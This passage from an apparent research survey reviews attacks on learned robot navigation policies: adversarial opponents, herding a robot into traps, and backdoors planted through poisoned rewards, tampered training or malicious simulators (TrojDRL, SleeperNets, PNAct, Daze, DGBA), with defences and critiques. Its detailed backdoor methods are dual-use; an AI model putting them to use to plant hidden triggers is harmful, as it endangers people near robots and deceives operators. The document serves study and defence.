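Defenders have responded mainly with more demanding tests. The 2021 study separately trained hundreds of adversaries against each finished policy, including its defence, and took the lowest reward that any of them caused. Of the tests, this one comes closest to simulating an attacker who knows the defence. Certificates are a stronger response because they hold for every attack within ε, including attacks not yet invented. WocaR also aims to calculate a lower bound on reward under all permitted attacks, but it relies on a neural network's estimate,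 so the bound is not guaranteed.

The two driving and collision-avoidance studies offer less evidence. The attack on Lütjens's robot assumed that the robot would follow its ordinary Q-values rather than the certified rule. An attacker who knew the rule could try to make every direction look dangerous. Lütjens and colleagues acknowledge that their robot might run away or stop when every action could lead to a collision, so an attacker could use the defence to bring the robot to a standstill. Fan, Wei and colleagues measured collisions only under their own adversary, the kind their car had trained against. For gradient attacks and random noise, they reported how far the acceleration changed but not whether the car crashed.

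These replies leave open which ε is realistic. Training for errors of 5 centimetres does not guarantee protection against a laser that makes distances appear 2 metres too long. A printed patch also violates the assumption, because it changes a few pixels greatly rather than every pixel slightly, and Liang and colleagues leave patch attacks to future work. Raising ε to cover such cases would make B(s) so large that a cautious policy might hardly move. Lütjens's robot showed this kind of excessive caution when it fled from the pedestrian.

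## Other robots and people as attackers, from 2019

Falsifying a robot's sensor readings requires access to its software or equipment that can mislead its sensors. An attacker can instead interfere with the robot by walking in front of it. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) described this threat model for systems trained by reinforcement learning. The attacker can influence the victim's observations only by moving a body in a shared space, not by adding noise to chosen pixels or making a building disappear. The sensor readings are therefore all correct, but unlike an obstacle placed in advance, the attacker can respond to everything the robot does.

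### Herding a robot into a trap

In the same year, Li, He and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Intelligent Attack against Mobile Robots with Obstacle-avoidance*, used one simulated robot to drive another into a chosen place, such as a pothole, a cage or an area without a radio signal. At the start, the attacking robot knows nothing about the victim's software or destination. It works in four steps:

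1. Provoke: The attacker approaches from the front and the sides until the victim turns away, which reveals the area in which the victim detects obstacles. After each encounter, the victim heads straight for its goal again. The attacker finds the goal where these straight paths meet.
2. Record: The attacker takes up various positions near the victim and records the victim's speed, heading and next movement each time.
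3. Model: A statistical method called support vector regression turns these recordings into a model that predicts how the victim will react to an obstacle in any nearby position.
4. Herd: The attacker waits beside the victim's route. When the victim arrives, the attacker uses the model to compare many possible positions, and moves to the one that should bring the victim closest to the trap. It repeats this at every step.

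A potential field planner shows why this can work. Suppose the goal pulls the robot east at 0.2 metres per second, and an attacker to the south-east repels it at 0.2 metres per second to the west and 0.2 to the north. The eastward and westward parts cancel, so the robot drives north. As it moves, the goal's pull turns towards the south-east, so the attacker has to keep adjusting its position.

In simulation, Li and colleagues attacked a car-like robot that used the dynamic window approach and another that could move in any direction and used a potential field. The car-like robot travelled 5.52 metres under attack to reach one trap and 18.35 metres to reach a more distant one. In a cruder attack, the attacker moved in the direction of the victim's predicted next move, but it could not push the victim consistently.

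In a second, less conspicuous version of the attack, the attacker stands still whenever the victim is already getting closer to the trap, because an obstacle that stays nearby for a long time might raise an alarm. The attacker moved in only 20 of 169 steps on the way to one trap and 78 of 509 on the way to the other. The victim's path was 19% longer for the nearer trap and 11% longer for the farther one.

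The 2022 journal version, *Intelligent Physical Attack Against Mobile Robots With Obstacle-Avoidance*, added trials with small robots on a 5 by 3 metre laboratory floor. Ceiling cameras tracked the robots, and the attacker could move at about 43 centimetres per second, twice the victim's top speed. From 200 recorded reactions, the attacker located the victim's goal to within 8 centimetres.

The paper shows two herding runs, both with other obstacles on the floor. In each, the attacker drove the victim to a trap about 2 metres from its goal. In the less conspicuous run, the attacker moved in 44% of the steps. These runs show that the attack can work on real robots, but the paper gives no success rate over repeated attempts.

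### Would it work on a learned policy?

None of these victims used a learned policy. Li and colleagues argue that the attack applies to almost any avoidance method, including neural networks, because it relies only on visible motion and a trained network generally responds the same way to the same situation. They did not test this. The claim is plausible for a policy that reliably turns away from obstacles, but a camera-based policy may also react to the attacker's shape or the background, and a policy with memory may react differently to the same scene. In either case, 200 recordings might not be enough to predict the robot's movements.

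The experiments also favoured the attacker in ways unrelated to learning. The 2019 version assumes that the attacker is faster than the victim, observes it without error and faces no countermeasures. A person on foot could not keep up with Coco 2 at its top speed of 13 miles per hour, although it presumably goes much slower among pedestrians. The trap in the laboratory was a point on the floor, whereas a delivery robot's cost map might mark a real pothole as impassable.

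### A blocker that wins by lying down

Gleave and colleagues attacked learned policies for two-player games, not for navigation. The policies controlled simulated robots and had learned by self-play, in which a system practises against other learning players, including older versions of those players. In one of the games, *You Shall Not Pass*, a humanoid runner has to get past a humanoid blocker to a finish line.

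The attacker controls the blocker and can observe the runner's actions but not its network parameters. The runner's policy no longer changes, so the attacker can train a blocker against it with PPO. The blocker receives a reward only at the end of each game, based on whether it wins.

The resulting blocker never stands up. It falls to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner then falls over without the two touching.

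| Runner | Games won by a normal blocker | Games won by the trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 86% |
| Unable to see the blocker's position | 78% | 1% |
| Retrained against both blockers | 57% | About 10% |

For the second row, Gleave and colleagues replaced the blocker's position in the runner's observation with a fixed, typical one. This made the runner worse against a normal blocker, as expected, but almost unbeatable against the adversary. The adversary must therefore have been winning through what the runner observed rather than by getting in its way.

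Strange behaviour alone was not enough. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games.

The attack's success varied with the victim and the type of body. In a sumo game, a player loses by falling, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than normal opponents did. It did even worse when the players had simple four-legged bodies instead of humanoid ones. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an attacker has more influence when it controls more of the victim's input. The opponent's joints account for 24 numbers in that input with the humanoid body and 15 with the four-legged one.

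If a navigation policy receives only each pedestrian's position and speed, a single attacker controls very few of its inputs. An attacker can change more of the input to a camera-based policy, because posture and clothing also affect the image. An odd posture might make a wheeled robot brake, swerve or take a longer route, but it will not make the robot fall over.

### Millions of practice steps

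An attacker needs no special access during the attack, but does need it to prepare. Each adversary practised for 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores and was less than 3% of the victims' training. Against a physical robot that makes ten decisions per second, the same practice would take 23 days without a break. An attacker would therefore need a copy of the victim's policy to run in a simulator, or a substitute that behaves similarly.

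*Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests that an attacker may only need to train against a substitute for the target robot. In its experiments, a simulated human learned movements that made robots trained with PPO perform worse, even though the robots only observed the human. These movements also worked on robots that the attacker had not trained against.

### Why retraining did not stop the next opponent

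Gleave and colleagues tried to defend the runner by training it further against the adversary that had beaten it. This cut that adversary's win rate from 87% to around 10%. However, a runner trained only against this adversary could no longer play well against a normal blocker. Training against both opponents largely prevented this, although the runner still did somewhat worse against the normal blocker than before.

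The researchers then ran the same attack on the retrained runners. The new adversaries won at least as often as the old one had against the original runner. Retraining had corrected the runners' reactions to one opponent's postures but had not taught them to handle every posture an opponent could take.

Gleave and colleagues conclude that retraining does seem to protect against attacks that rely on confusing the victim. The old adversary had made the runner fall without touching it, whereas the new ones lay flat on the ground and tripped it. They propose adding new opponents throughout training, so that the policy cannot adapt to just one.

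In the 2022 study, the adversarial effect was no longer apparent when the robots trained alongside humans who walked naturally, which offers some support for broader training. The robots' networks still gave weight to the observations of the human, so they had not simply learned to ignore people.

### Crowds that ignore the robot

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested a learned crowd-navigation policy against a pedestrian who deliberately tries to delay it or make it crash. The difficult pedestrians in these studies are usually people who pay no attention to the robot. *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* (2026), for example, uses "non-cooperative" for pedestrians whose behaviour the robot does not affect.

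People can expose a weakness in a robot's training without meaning to. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) compared policies trained among simulated people who made way with policies trained among simulated people who did not. The first group had few collisions when people made way, but failed to cope when they did not. The second group had few collisions in both settings, and did better than the first even among people who made way. A hostile pedestrian could exploit the first group's weakness by not stepping aside.

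*Learning When to Adapt* (2026) describes a policy that becomes more cautious near people who do not react to it. It succeeded in all 30 trials with virtual pedestrians, compared with 23 for a less cautious policy that took more direct routes, and its paths were 26.3% shorter than those of a policy that was always cautious. An attacker might defeat this approach by making way at first and then stepping back into the gap, but the trials did not test this. Using a learned estimate of people's reactions while the robot drives remains future work.

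Any test with a hostile pedestrian would need a comparison with ordinary crowds, because learned policies already fail fairly often among them. In *TASC* (2026), a simulated service robot reached goals 3 to 7 metres away in 93.4% of trips among five pedestrians and 78.8% among ten. Some of these pedestrians stopped at random, but none tried to obstruct the robot.

Robots that share narrow routes can also block one another without any attacker. *PC2P* (2026) calls such deadlocks unavoidable when many robots plan routes through the same space. *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* (2025) tested groups of four, six and eight robots at a doorway and in a 1.5-metre-wide corridor with two-way traffic. Its method detects a deadlock and hands the robots involved to a classical coordination program. The robots in both studies cooperate. Neither study measures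 how much delay a hostile robot could cause by refusing to make its assigned move and keeping the others stuck.

### A learned flaw or necessary caution

A pedestrian who stands in front of a delivery robot will stop it, whether it uses A* or a neural network, and a robot that kept going would be dangerous. Gleave and colleagues note that even the best possible policy may be exploitable in a cooperative task such as driving, so they chose games in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

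Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, use a measure that can separate the two problems:

exploitability = V* − (the policy's result against its worst opponent)

Here V* is the result that the best possible policy can guarantee against any opponent. Suppose a robot has to get through a doorway, and a determined person can block even the best safe policy in 40% of attempts. V* is then a success rate of 60%. If a learned policy succeeds in 25% of attempts against its worst opponent, its exploitability is 35 percentage points. Better training could raise its success rate to 60%, but to exceed that the robot would have to push past people.

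Nobody can calculate V* for a busy street, but Wu, Yang and colleagues estimated exploitability in a game between two four-legged robots on a 5.2 by 3 metre field. Each robot tries to reach the other's end first, and loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers first trained a safety filter against an opponent that tries to make the robot fail, then trained the playing policy with the filter in place.

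In simulation, this policy had the lowest estimated exploitability of nine methods. The estimate is the margin by which the strongest opponent tested beat each policy, so a stronger opponent could raise the estimate.

The researchers also had real robots play against a person. One comparison policy left the field while turning and fell while chasing the person, and another collided with the person. These are learned flaws, because the robot could have avoided each failure without giving up necessary caution. The experiment is the closest recent test of learned movement against a hostile human, but it involved a competitive game rather than a delivery. The paper's proof that a policy cannot be exploited assumes a perfect filter and an opponent who makes only safe moves, so it does not cover a person who is willing to be hit.

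The fallen humanoid also exploited a learned flaw, since the runner did better when it could not see its opponent. The herding attack mainly exploited necessary caution, because turning away from an approaching robot is usually right. The victim was vulnerable because it treated each encounter separately and never detected that the same obstacle kept driving it away from its goal. Engineers could add a check for this pattern to a classical planner or a learned policy without making the robot less careful around people.

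## Backdoors planted during training, from 2019

An attacker who can interfere with training can plant a backdoor, a new reaction that stays hidden until the robot encounters its trigger. A hostile pedestrian, by contrast, can only exploit reactions that the policy already has. Remote-access functions that manufacturers leave in their products are also called backdoors, but they involve no training. Pan and colleagues had to compute the printed picture they showed to a toy robot, because it exploited weaknesses in an unmodified policy. A backdoor attacker can choose almost any pattern as the trigger and train the policy to react to it.

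### Obedient with the trigger, normal without it

Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, presented what they believed to be the first backdoor attack on deep reinforcement learning. They trained policies for six Atari games. The attacker wanted a policy that would do as badly as possible when a trigger appeared on the screen, for instance by always choosing an action the attacker had picked, but would otherwise earn almost the same reward as an ordinary policy. The trigger also had to have little effect on an ordinary policy, because if the pattern itself might cause the harm, the experiment would provide no evidence of a backdoor.

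In the game Breakout, the trigger was a 3-by-3-pixel patch in a corner of the image. While the patch was visible, a backdoored policy lost a life after 24 steps on average, and an ordinary policy after 723. Without the patch, the averages were 660 steps for the backdoored policy and 613 for the ordinary one, so a tester comparing them in normal play would have found nothing wrong with the backdoored policy.

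Ordinary tests cover the situations that developers expect, and more test drives won't reveal a backdoor if its trigger never appears in them. The trigger is also hard to guess. A 3-by-3-pixel patch can fit in 6,724 places in an 84-by-84-pixel image, so even if every pixel in the patch were either black or white, a tester would have about 3.4 million combinations of place and pattern to try. The policy may react to near matches, which would shorten the search, but the tester doesn't know whether the trigger is a patch at all.

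### Rewards for obeying

The most direct way to plant a backdoor is to change the rewards. TrojDRL adds the trigger to a few observations during training. If the policy then takes the attacker's action, the reward becomes +1. Otherwise it becomes −1. Both values are within the normal range. The −1 is needed because this kind of training compares each action with the average for the same state. If every action earned +1 when the trigger was visible, the policy would learn to expect high rewards but not which action to take. A second version of the attack uses this effect by rewarding random actions, which makes the policy behave erratically when the trigger appears.

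Kiourti and colleagues needed to alter only 20,000 of 80 million training steps, or one in 4,000. The resulting policies chose the attacker's action 99% to 100% of the time when the trigger was visible.

The study covered two kinds of attacker. A company that runs the training as a service can change observations, actions and rewards. Someone who only supplies the training environment can change observations and rewards, but has to wait until the policy takes the target action on its own. This restriction made little difference in Breakout, where the second attacker's policy lost a life after 26 steps.

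BadRL (Cui et al., 2024) chooses more carefully which steps to poison. It uses a separate Q-network, trained on the victim's task, to find the states in which the attacker's action would do the most harm. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) points out that this requires full access to the victim's training environment, which an outsider is unlikely to have if that environment is proprietary.

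### Why a fixed reward can fail

Rathbun and colleagues proved that an attacker using rewards of fixed size cannot plant a backdoor in every task. Suppose the trigger appears when a robot is beside a wall, and the attacker wants the robot to turn left into it. Driving straight leads to a state worth 50, and turning left leads to a state worth −80. A discount factor of 0.9 reduces these values to 45 and −72. If the attacker gives a reward of −1 for driving straight and +1 for turning left, the totals become 44 and −71, so the robot still drives straight.

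The attacker could raise the reward to 100, which would make turning left worth 28 and driving straight −55. But a policy that receives 100 every time it follows the trigger would also be rewarded for seeking the trigger out. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the policy learns to take a slow path instead of a fast one because the slow path offers more of these false rewards, and the developers would probably notice such a detour.

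SleeperNets avoids both problems by editing training runs after they end. The attacker has broken into the computer that trains the policy, and uses the recorded rewards to estimate V, the value of the state that followed each poisoned step. The new reward cancels that value:

altered reward = (1 for the attacker's action, 0 for any other) − γ × V(next state)

When the training program evaluates the action, it adds γ × V(next state) back, so only the first part is left. In the example, turning left is now worth 1 and driving straight is worth 0, whatever happens afterwards. A matching correction to the previous step's reward keeps the trigger from making the steps leading to it look better or worse. With exact values, the best policy for the altered task always obeys the trigger and is also the best policy for the original task.

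SleeperNets reached a 100% attack success rate on Safety Car, a simulated robot navigation task, and kept 96.5% of an unpoisoned policy's return. A version of TrojDRL that did not change the actions reached 86.7% and kept 81.3% of the return. BadRL, with a hand-made trigger, reached 70.6% and kept 83.6%. Rathbun and colleagues measured attack success by adding the trigger to the observations from a normal trip and calculating how likely the policy was to choose the target action. The robot did not drive under attack, so these rates do not measure how often it would have crashed.

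The altered rewards can be conspicuous. In the example, they are −45 for driving straight and +73 for turning left. Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge that a defender might find them by looking for outliers.

### A robot that stops being careful

A robot can also learn to respect a safety limit during training, as the ROSMASTER R2 did. *PNAct* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) planted a backdoor that disables such a limit.

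The attacker either controls the whole training process, as a contractor might, or publishes a trained model for others to download. The attacker starts with two policies, one that stays within the safety limit and one that maximizes only reward. The backdoored policy learns to imitate the safe policy in normal scenes and the reward-only policy when the trigger is present. In each case, training also pushes it away from the other policy's actions.

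The trigger is an arrangement of five vases, one in the middle and four around it. An attacker could activate the backdoor just by moving the vases into place, without printing anything or tampering with the robot's data. The experiments tested only one exact arrangement, so they don't show how precisely the vases would have to be placed.

In one simulated task, a robot had to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas, and Guo and colleagues counted an average cost of up to 25 as safe. In a typical setting, the backdoored policy's average cost over 100 trips was 22.6 with the vases placed randomly and 45.9 with the vases in the trigger positions. An ordinary safety-trained policy had a cost of 26.3 with the vases in the trigger positions, so the arrangement alone does not explain the increase.

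The backdoored robot's reward also rose, from 15.9 to 21.7, because driving through hazards is quicker. An operator who tracked only reward would see an improvement. Costs varied so much between trips, with a standard deviation of 25 even without the trigger, that one dangerous trip would not reveal the backdoor. In tests of three simulated robots with 15 training settings each, 40 of the 45 policies met the paper's criteria for both harm and concealment.

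### A simulator that never touches the rewards

The earlier attacks require control over either the rewards or the training program, and a simulator's developer usually has neither. Simulators such as MuJoCo and PyBullet receive an action and return the next state, while the customer's own program computes the reward. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, February 2026) showed that a malicious simulator can still plant a backdoor, using an attack called Daze.

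The simulator works correctly most of the time, but occasionally adds the trigger to an observation. If the policy responds with the attacker's action, the simulator does not carry it out. It returns the same scene without the trigger, and the policy continues normally. If the policy responds in any other way, the simulator replaces the policy's commands with random ones for several steps, during which the robot is "dazed" and usually does badly.

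Suppose a robot has stopped at a crossing because another robot is coming. Waiting is worth 90, turning right 50, turning left 40 and driving forward 20. The average of the four is 50. Now the trigger appears, and the attacker's action is "forward":

- If the policy chooses "forward", the simulator removes the trigger, the policy waits, and the outcome is worth 90.
- If the policy chooses "wait", the simulator substitutes a random action, and the outcome is worth 50 on average, or less if the random spell goes on.

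In the simulator, "forward" is therefore the best response to the trigger. On a physical robot, nothing intercepts the command, so the robot drives into the crossing, which was the worst of the four actions.

The customer's reward program works properly throughout. It gives low rewards after disobedience because the simulated robot really is driving badly, so checking the rewards would reveal nothing wrong. TrojDRL and SleeperNets, by contrast, produce rewards that don't match what happened.

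### Two theorems and the assumption beneath them

Rathbun and colleagues proved that the best possible policy in the tampered simulator takes the attacker's action in every state that contains the trigger, because obeying carries no penalty and disobeying leads to random actions. They also proved that this policy is the best one for the original task when no trigger is present. A policy that always obeys never has its actions randomized, so apart from the trigger it trains on exactly the task the customer intended.

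Both proofs assume that acting at random is never part of the best behaviour. In symbols, a good policy has to satisfy

V(s) > average of Q(s, a′) over all actions a′

in every state s. Here V(s) is the value of following the policy from s, and Q(s, a′) is the usual Q-value. At the crossing, 90 is greater than 50, so the condition holds. It fails where all actions are equally good, as when a robot can choose between two routes of the same length. Rathbun and colleagues argue that this rarely matters in practice, since the random spell will probably carry the robot into a later state where a wrong action does cost something.

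The assumption is reasonable for navigation, because almost no robot reaches its goal by moving at random. A more important restriction is that the theorems describe the best policy, which training only approaches. They also don't cover the step from simulation to hardware, where a real object has to look enough like the simulated trigger.

One experiment supports the explanation that random spells create the obedience. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with the trigger in 1% of steps, the attack success rate was 40% with the shortest spells and 96% with the longest. Showing the trigger more often did not consistently raise the success rate.

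### Simulated success and a foam cross

The researchers built two tasks to test Daze on robots. In "Intersection", a TurtleBot must let another TurtleBot pass before crossing, and the attacker's command is to drive forward at full speed. In "Waiter", a Fetch service robot carries a ball on a plate to a table, and the attacker's command is to turn sharply left at full speed. Both policies receive a series of eight images from a depth camera, which records distances instead of colours.

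The table gives averages over five training runs per method. Rathbun and colleagues list these results under "real world" environments but measured them in simulation.

| Training | Intersection: attack success | Intersection: return without trigger | Waiter: attack success | Waiter: return without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 238.4 | – | 441.3 |
| Daze | 92.3% | 226.7 | 93.2% | 392.7 |
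| TrojDRL, adapted to steering | 65.5% | 223.8 | 5.4% | 375.4 |
| SleeperNets, adapted to steering | 99.8% | 158.6 | 74.5% | 404.3 |

Daze reduced the ordinary return by 5% in the first task and 11% in the second. A customer might not notice even the larger drop, because returns differed between Daze's training runs by about twice as much. A customer who owns only the tampered simulator also has no unpoisoned policy for comparison.

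An attack counted as successful in a given state if both parts of the policy's command were within 0.2 of the attacker's target, on a scale from −1 to 1. This is easier in "Intersection" because a robot with a clear crossing drives forward at speed anyway. A policy that always drove forward would score close to 100% without a backdoor. The paper does not report how often the unpoisoned policy gave the target command, so some of the 92.3% may be ordinary driving. The rate for "Waiter" is more convincing because a robot balancing a ball has no reason to turn sharply left.

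The trigger appeared in 1% of training steps, but Daze's random spells took up another 2.3% in "Intersection" and 1.7% in "Waiter". The other attacks altered only the 1%, although Rathbun and colleagues found that altering more steps did not improve them.

For the hardware runs, the researchers hung a plus-shaped piece of foam from the ceiling in front of the robot. The TurtleBot waited for the other robot and then crossed when the foam was absent, but in one filmed run with the foam, it began to stop, then drove on and hit the other robot. The Fetch robot, also with the foam in view, turned left into a wall and dropped the ball. Speed recordings from two runs per task match the videos. With the foam in view, the TurtleBot hardly ever turned, and the Fetch robot turned almost only left.

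These runs show that a backdoor planted in a simulator can work on a physical robot, but the paper gives no success rate for hardware. The researchers also made the real rooms almost identical to the simulated ones and surrounded them with flat walls. They report no run in which an unpoisoned robot faced the foam cross. A large object hanging in front of a depth camera might disturb any policy, which is why Kiourti and colleagues had required a harmless trigger. An unpoisoned policy would be unlikely to respond with exactly the attacker's command in both tasks, but a few runs with an unpoisoned robot would have tested this.

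### A printed patch on the floor

*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (January 2026) reports success rates on a physical robot for its diffusion-guided backdoor attack (DGBA). The target was a TurtleBot3 that steers with a colour camera and LiDAR. A patch on the floor changes the camera image but not the LiDAR readings, which vary from one trip to the next. The policy therefore receives the same patch alongside different LiDAR readings, and according to the paper, this is why backdoors with one fixed trigger fail on real robots.

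DGBA trains the policy on a family of patches. A diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into images, produces a new patch for each poisoned step. DGBA also varies the size and brightness of the patches and partly covers some of them to imitate what a real camera might see. Each patch takes up less than 4% of the image. For the test, the researchers printed one patch from the family and placed it on the robot's route.

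The attack poisons only the 5% of training steps with the largest advantage, because these steps influence learning the most. A step's advantage is the difference between how well it turned out and how well it was predicted to turn out.

The researchers trained every policy in simulation and tested it on the real robot. Clean success is the share of patch-free trials in which the robot reached its goal without a collision. Attack success is the share of trials with a patch in which the robot carried out the attacker's command: turn left, turn right, drive straight towards an obstacle, or stop.

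| Attack | PPO: clean success | PPO: attack success | TRPO: clean success | TRPO: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – | 93.4% | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% | 82.5% | 43.9% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% | 88.2% | 46.5% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% | 87.9% | 11.9% |
| DGBA | 89.1% | 83.5% | 90.7% | 76.3% |

The researchers then tested the attack on the PPO policy with one part of DGBA removed at a time. Attack success fell from 83.5% to 43.4% when they used a single fixed patch instead of the generated family, to 56.7% without the variations in size and brightness, and to 51.6% when they chose the training steps at random. Poisoning 15% of steps instead of 5% raised attack success to 89.4% but lowered clean success to 81.6%.

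All three parts seem to matter, but these results do not establish that changing LiDAR readings are the reason. A printed patch also looks different to the camera as the angle and light change, and a policy trained on many patches should cope better with that too. Repeating the test on a policy without LiDAR would separate the two explanations. DGBA with a fixed patch did worse than BadRL, which is odd because BadRL also uses a fixed trigger. The fixed patch in that comparison may have been a poor one.

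### What DGBA's attacker really needs

*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* describes an attacker who can only add patches to a small part of the training data and cannot change the reward function. But after each normal PPO update, the paper's algorithm, DGBA, makes a second update that pushes the policy's speed and turning rate towards the attacker's values whenever a patch is visible. Ordinary PPO has no such step, and someone who only contributes images could not add it, so the attacker has to control the training program, like the contractor in PNAct.

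This also makes the comparison with the older attacks uneven. TrojDRL and SleeperNets alter rewards so that the policy discovers the target action during training, whereas DGBA shows it the target action directly. None of the ablations removes this step, so some of DGBA's lead may come from it rather than from the patches.

According to the paper's appendix, the robot earns reward for driving fast, loses a little for turning and for coming close to obstacles, and receives −1 for a collision. The appendix lists no reward for reaching the goal, and the policy's listed inputs don't include the goal's position. A policy trained this way could still reach the goal if the course happened to lead there, but the clean success rate of 89.1% would then measure safe driving along a course more than navigation to a chosen place. Alternatively, the appendix may leave out part of the reward.

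"Drive straight" is an easy command to plant because this reward already favours driving straight at full speed. The paper does not break its 83.5% down by command. It also does not give the number of trials, and without that the gap between 89.1% and 91.1% means little. As with the foam cross, the results include no test of an unpoisoned policy with the patch.

### The same attack at 21.3% and at 99.8%

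SleeperNets did worst of all in DGBA's tests and best of all in Daze's "Intersection". The two experiments differed in almost every respect.

| | DGBA's test | Daze's "Intersection" |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Physical robot | Simulation |
| Policy's input | Colour image and LiDAR distances | Eight depth images |
| Trigger | Printed floor patch | Simulated plus-shaped object |
| Attacker's command | Left, right, straight or stop | Full speed ahead |
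| What counts as success | The robot carries out the behaviour in a trial | The command is close to the target in a given state |
| Steps with the trigger in training | 5% | 1% |
| Performance without the trigger | 88.7% of trials, against 91.1% unpoisoned | Return of 158.6, against 238.4 unpoisoned |

The step from simulation to hardware probably explains part of the gap, since a printed patch never looks exactly like the one in training. It cannot explain all of it, because results also varied widely within Daze's other simulations, where the same adapted version of SleeperNets reached 74.5% on "Waiter", 3.3% on a running robot and 0% on a robot arm. SleeperNets was designed for policies that choose from a short list of actions, so each group had to adapt it to continuous steering. The result seems to depend heavily on that adaptation and on the task.

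The 99.8% attack success rate also came with a return one third below normal, and the five training runs differed greatly. Some of those policies may have learned to drive forward in any situation, which would produce both a high attack success rate and a low return. Neither figure reliably estimates how dangerous SleeperNets is to a real robot, and neither can be used to compare Daze with DGBA, which no one appears to have tested on the same machine.

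Rathbun and colleagues describe the hardware runs in Daze as, to the best of their knowledge, the first example of such backdoors working on real robots. DGBA, published a month earlier, does not explicitly claim to be first, but it notes that earlier studies stayed almost exclusively in simulation. Daze was not first by publication date, though the two groups probably worked at the same time, and neither paper cites the other.

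### Looking for a hidden trigger

In 2019, Kiourti and colleagues tested detectors that other researchers had developed for image classifiers. One of them, activation clustering, groups training inputs by the activity they cause inside the network, on the assumption that poisoned inputs will form a separate group. The poisoned inputs did not form a separate group when one step in 4,000 was poisoned. Even when a tenth of the sample carried the trigger, the method grouped these images with normal ones unless the tester chose exactly three groups.

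Neural Cleanse, which needs no training data, did better. It searches for a small pattern that makes the network give the same output for every image. In Breakout, it recovered a pattern close to the real patch. It failed when the backdoor caused random actions, because no single output stood out. Kiourti and colleagues also warned that the known detectors were all designed for networks that choose among a few outputs, while many robots take continuous speed and turning commands.

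The research programme TrojAI took up the problem soon afterwards. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the programme's evaluation team built its own backdoored policies as possible test cases, using simpler triggers that were not images. The team had early successes, but results were mixed when it moved on to groups of learning systems and to "treacherous turns", in which a policy behaves well for a time and then changes.

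Two later defences target reinforcement learning specifically. State sanitisation, by Bharti and colleagues (2022), filters each observation so that the policy receives only patterns that occur in clean data. BIRD, by Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), searches for a trigger that raises the policy's estimate of value and then removes the backdoor. This can work against TrojDRL because its false rewards raise the estimated value of triggered states. Guo and colleagues argue that BIRD does not apply to PNAct, which plants its backdoor without false rewards, but they did not test this.

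BIRD's search would probably find little after a Daze attack too, because the trigger doesn't raise a state's value for a policy that always obeys it. Rathbun and colleagues add that their own 2025 work broke both defences with triggers designed to evade them.

They also raise a more basic objection. Both defences compare the policy's behaviour with clean data, and a customer whose simulator is malicious has none. This is true of a customer who trains only in that simulator, but a company with recordings from its own robots has observations that did not come from it. It is unknown whether such recordings would be enough, because real and simulated images differ in many harmless ways, and a filter might remove those differences along with the trigger.

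Neither of the two 2026 attack papers tested a detector against its own attack. Rathbun and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house simulators as an immediate precaution, so that engineers can read the code. This doesn't help with a closed product or a cloud service, where the customer receives only the results.

Even a reviewer who can read the simulator's code could miss the attack. Developers routinely add random disturbances to a simulator to prepare policies for the real world, as in *NavRL++*, and Daze's trigger and periods of randomness could be mistaken for these. The reviewer would have to notice that one disturbance depends on how the policy responded to a particular pattern, whereas genuine disturbances occur regardless of what the policy does. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that future detectors look for this dependence, but warn that avoiding false alarms will be hard.

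An engineer could also check for Daze by replaying the recorded commands in a second, independent simulator and looking for steps where the two simulators disagree. When a policy obeys Daze's trigger, the simulated robot does not move as commanded, and when the policy disobeys, the robot makes movements that the policy did not command. Deliberate disturbances would also cause many harmless disagreements, so the engineer would have to switch them off first, but a careful attacker might make the backdoor switch off with them. No published test shows how well this check would work.

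## Hijacked robots since 2025, and the harm a wrong route can do

Researchers planted the backdoors described so far in their own robots. Since 2025, researchers have also shown that outsiders could command commercial robots that customers were already using, including delivery robots, robot dogs and humanoids. All of these cases came from ordinary software flaws, such as a server that did not check who owned a robot, and none involved an attack on a learned policy. The flaws would have been just as serious in robots that plan every route with A*.

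### Pudu's delivery robots, August 2025

Pudu Robotics makes BellaBot, a robot waiter with a cat's face, and other robots that clean, disinfect or carry goods inside buildings. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan estimated that Pudu held 23% of the market for such robots in 2024, according to Red Hot Cyber's *Hackable restaurant robots could serve sushi… at the attacker's home* (2025).

Pudu's online management service checked whether a user had logged in, but not whether the robot belonged to that user. *I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company* (BobDaHacker, 2025) reports that an outsider could send any robot anywhere, change its settings and read the records of its earlier calls. The robot's navigation would have worked normally, because the attacker would have changed only the destination.

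BobDaHacker describes several ways an attacker could misuse this access, such as diverting a hospital's medicine deliveries, sending cleaning robots into operating rooms, or cancelling all of a restaurant's robot tasks at its busiest hour. Neither account of the case reports that anyone did any of these things.

The researcher, BobDaHacker, wrote to Pudu's sales, support and technical teams on 12 August and to more than 50 employees on 21 August, but received no reply. BobDaHacker then warned large customers, including Skylark Holdings, which runs more than 7,000 restaurants in Japan. Pudu answered within 48 hours and fixed the flaws two days later. BobDaHacker at first accused the company of ignoring the reports until its revenue was at risk, but withdrew the accusation on 3 September after a meeting with Pudu. The first emails had not reached the right people, and the company had started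 on a fix as soon as it saw the report through other channels. Pudu has since set up an address for security reports.

### Two flaws in Unitree's robots, 2025

Unitree Robotics, which sells four-legged and humanoid robots, shipped its Go1 robot dog with a remote-access service it had not told owners about. According to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*, anyone who found the service's web interface could see where the robots were and watch live video from those that were online. They could also take full control of any robot whose owner had kept the default password.

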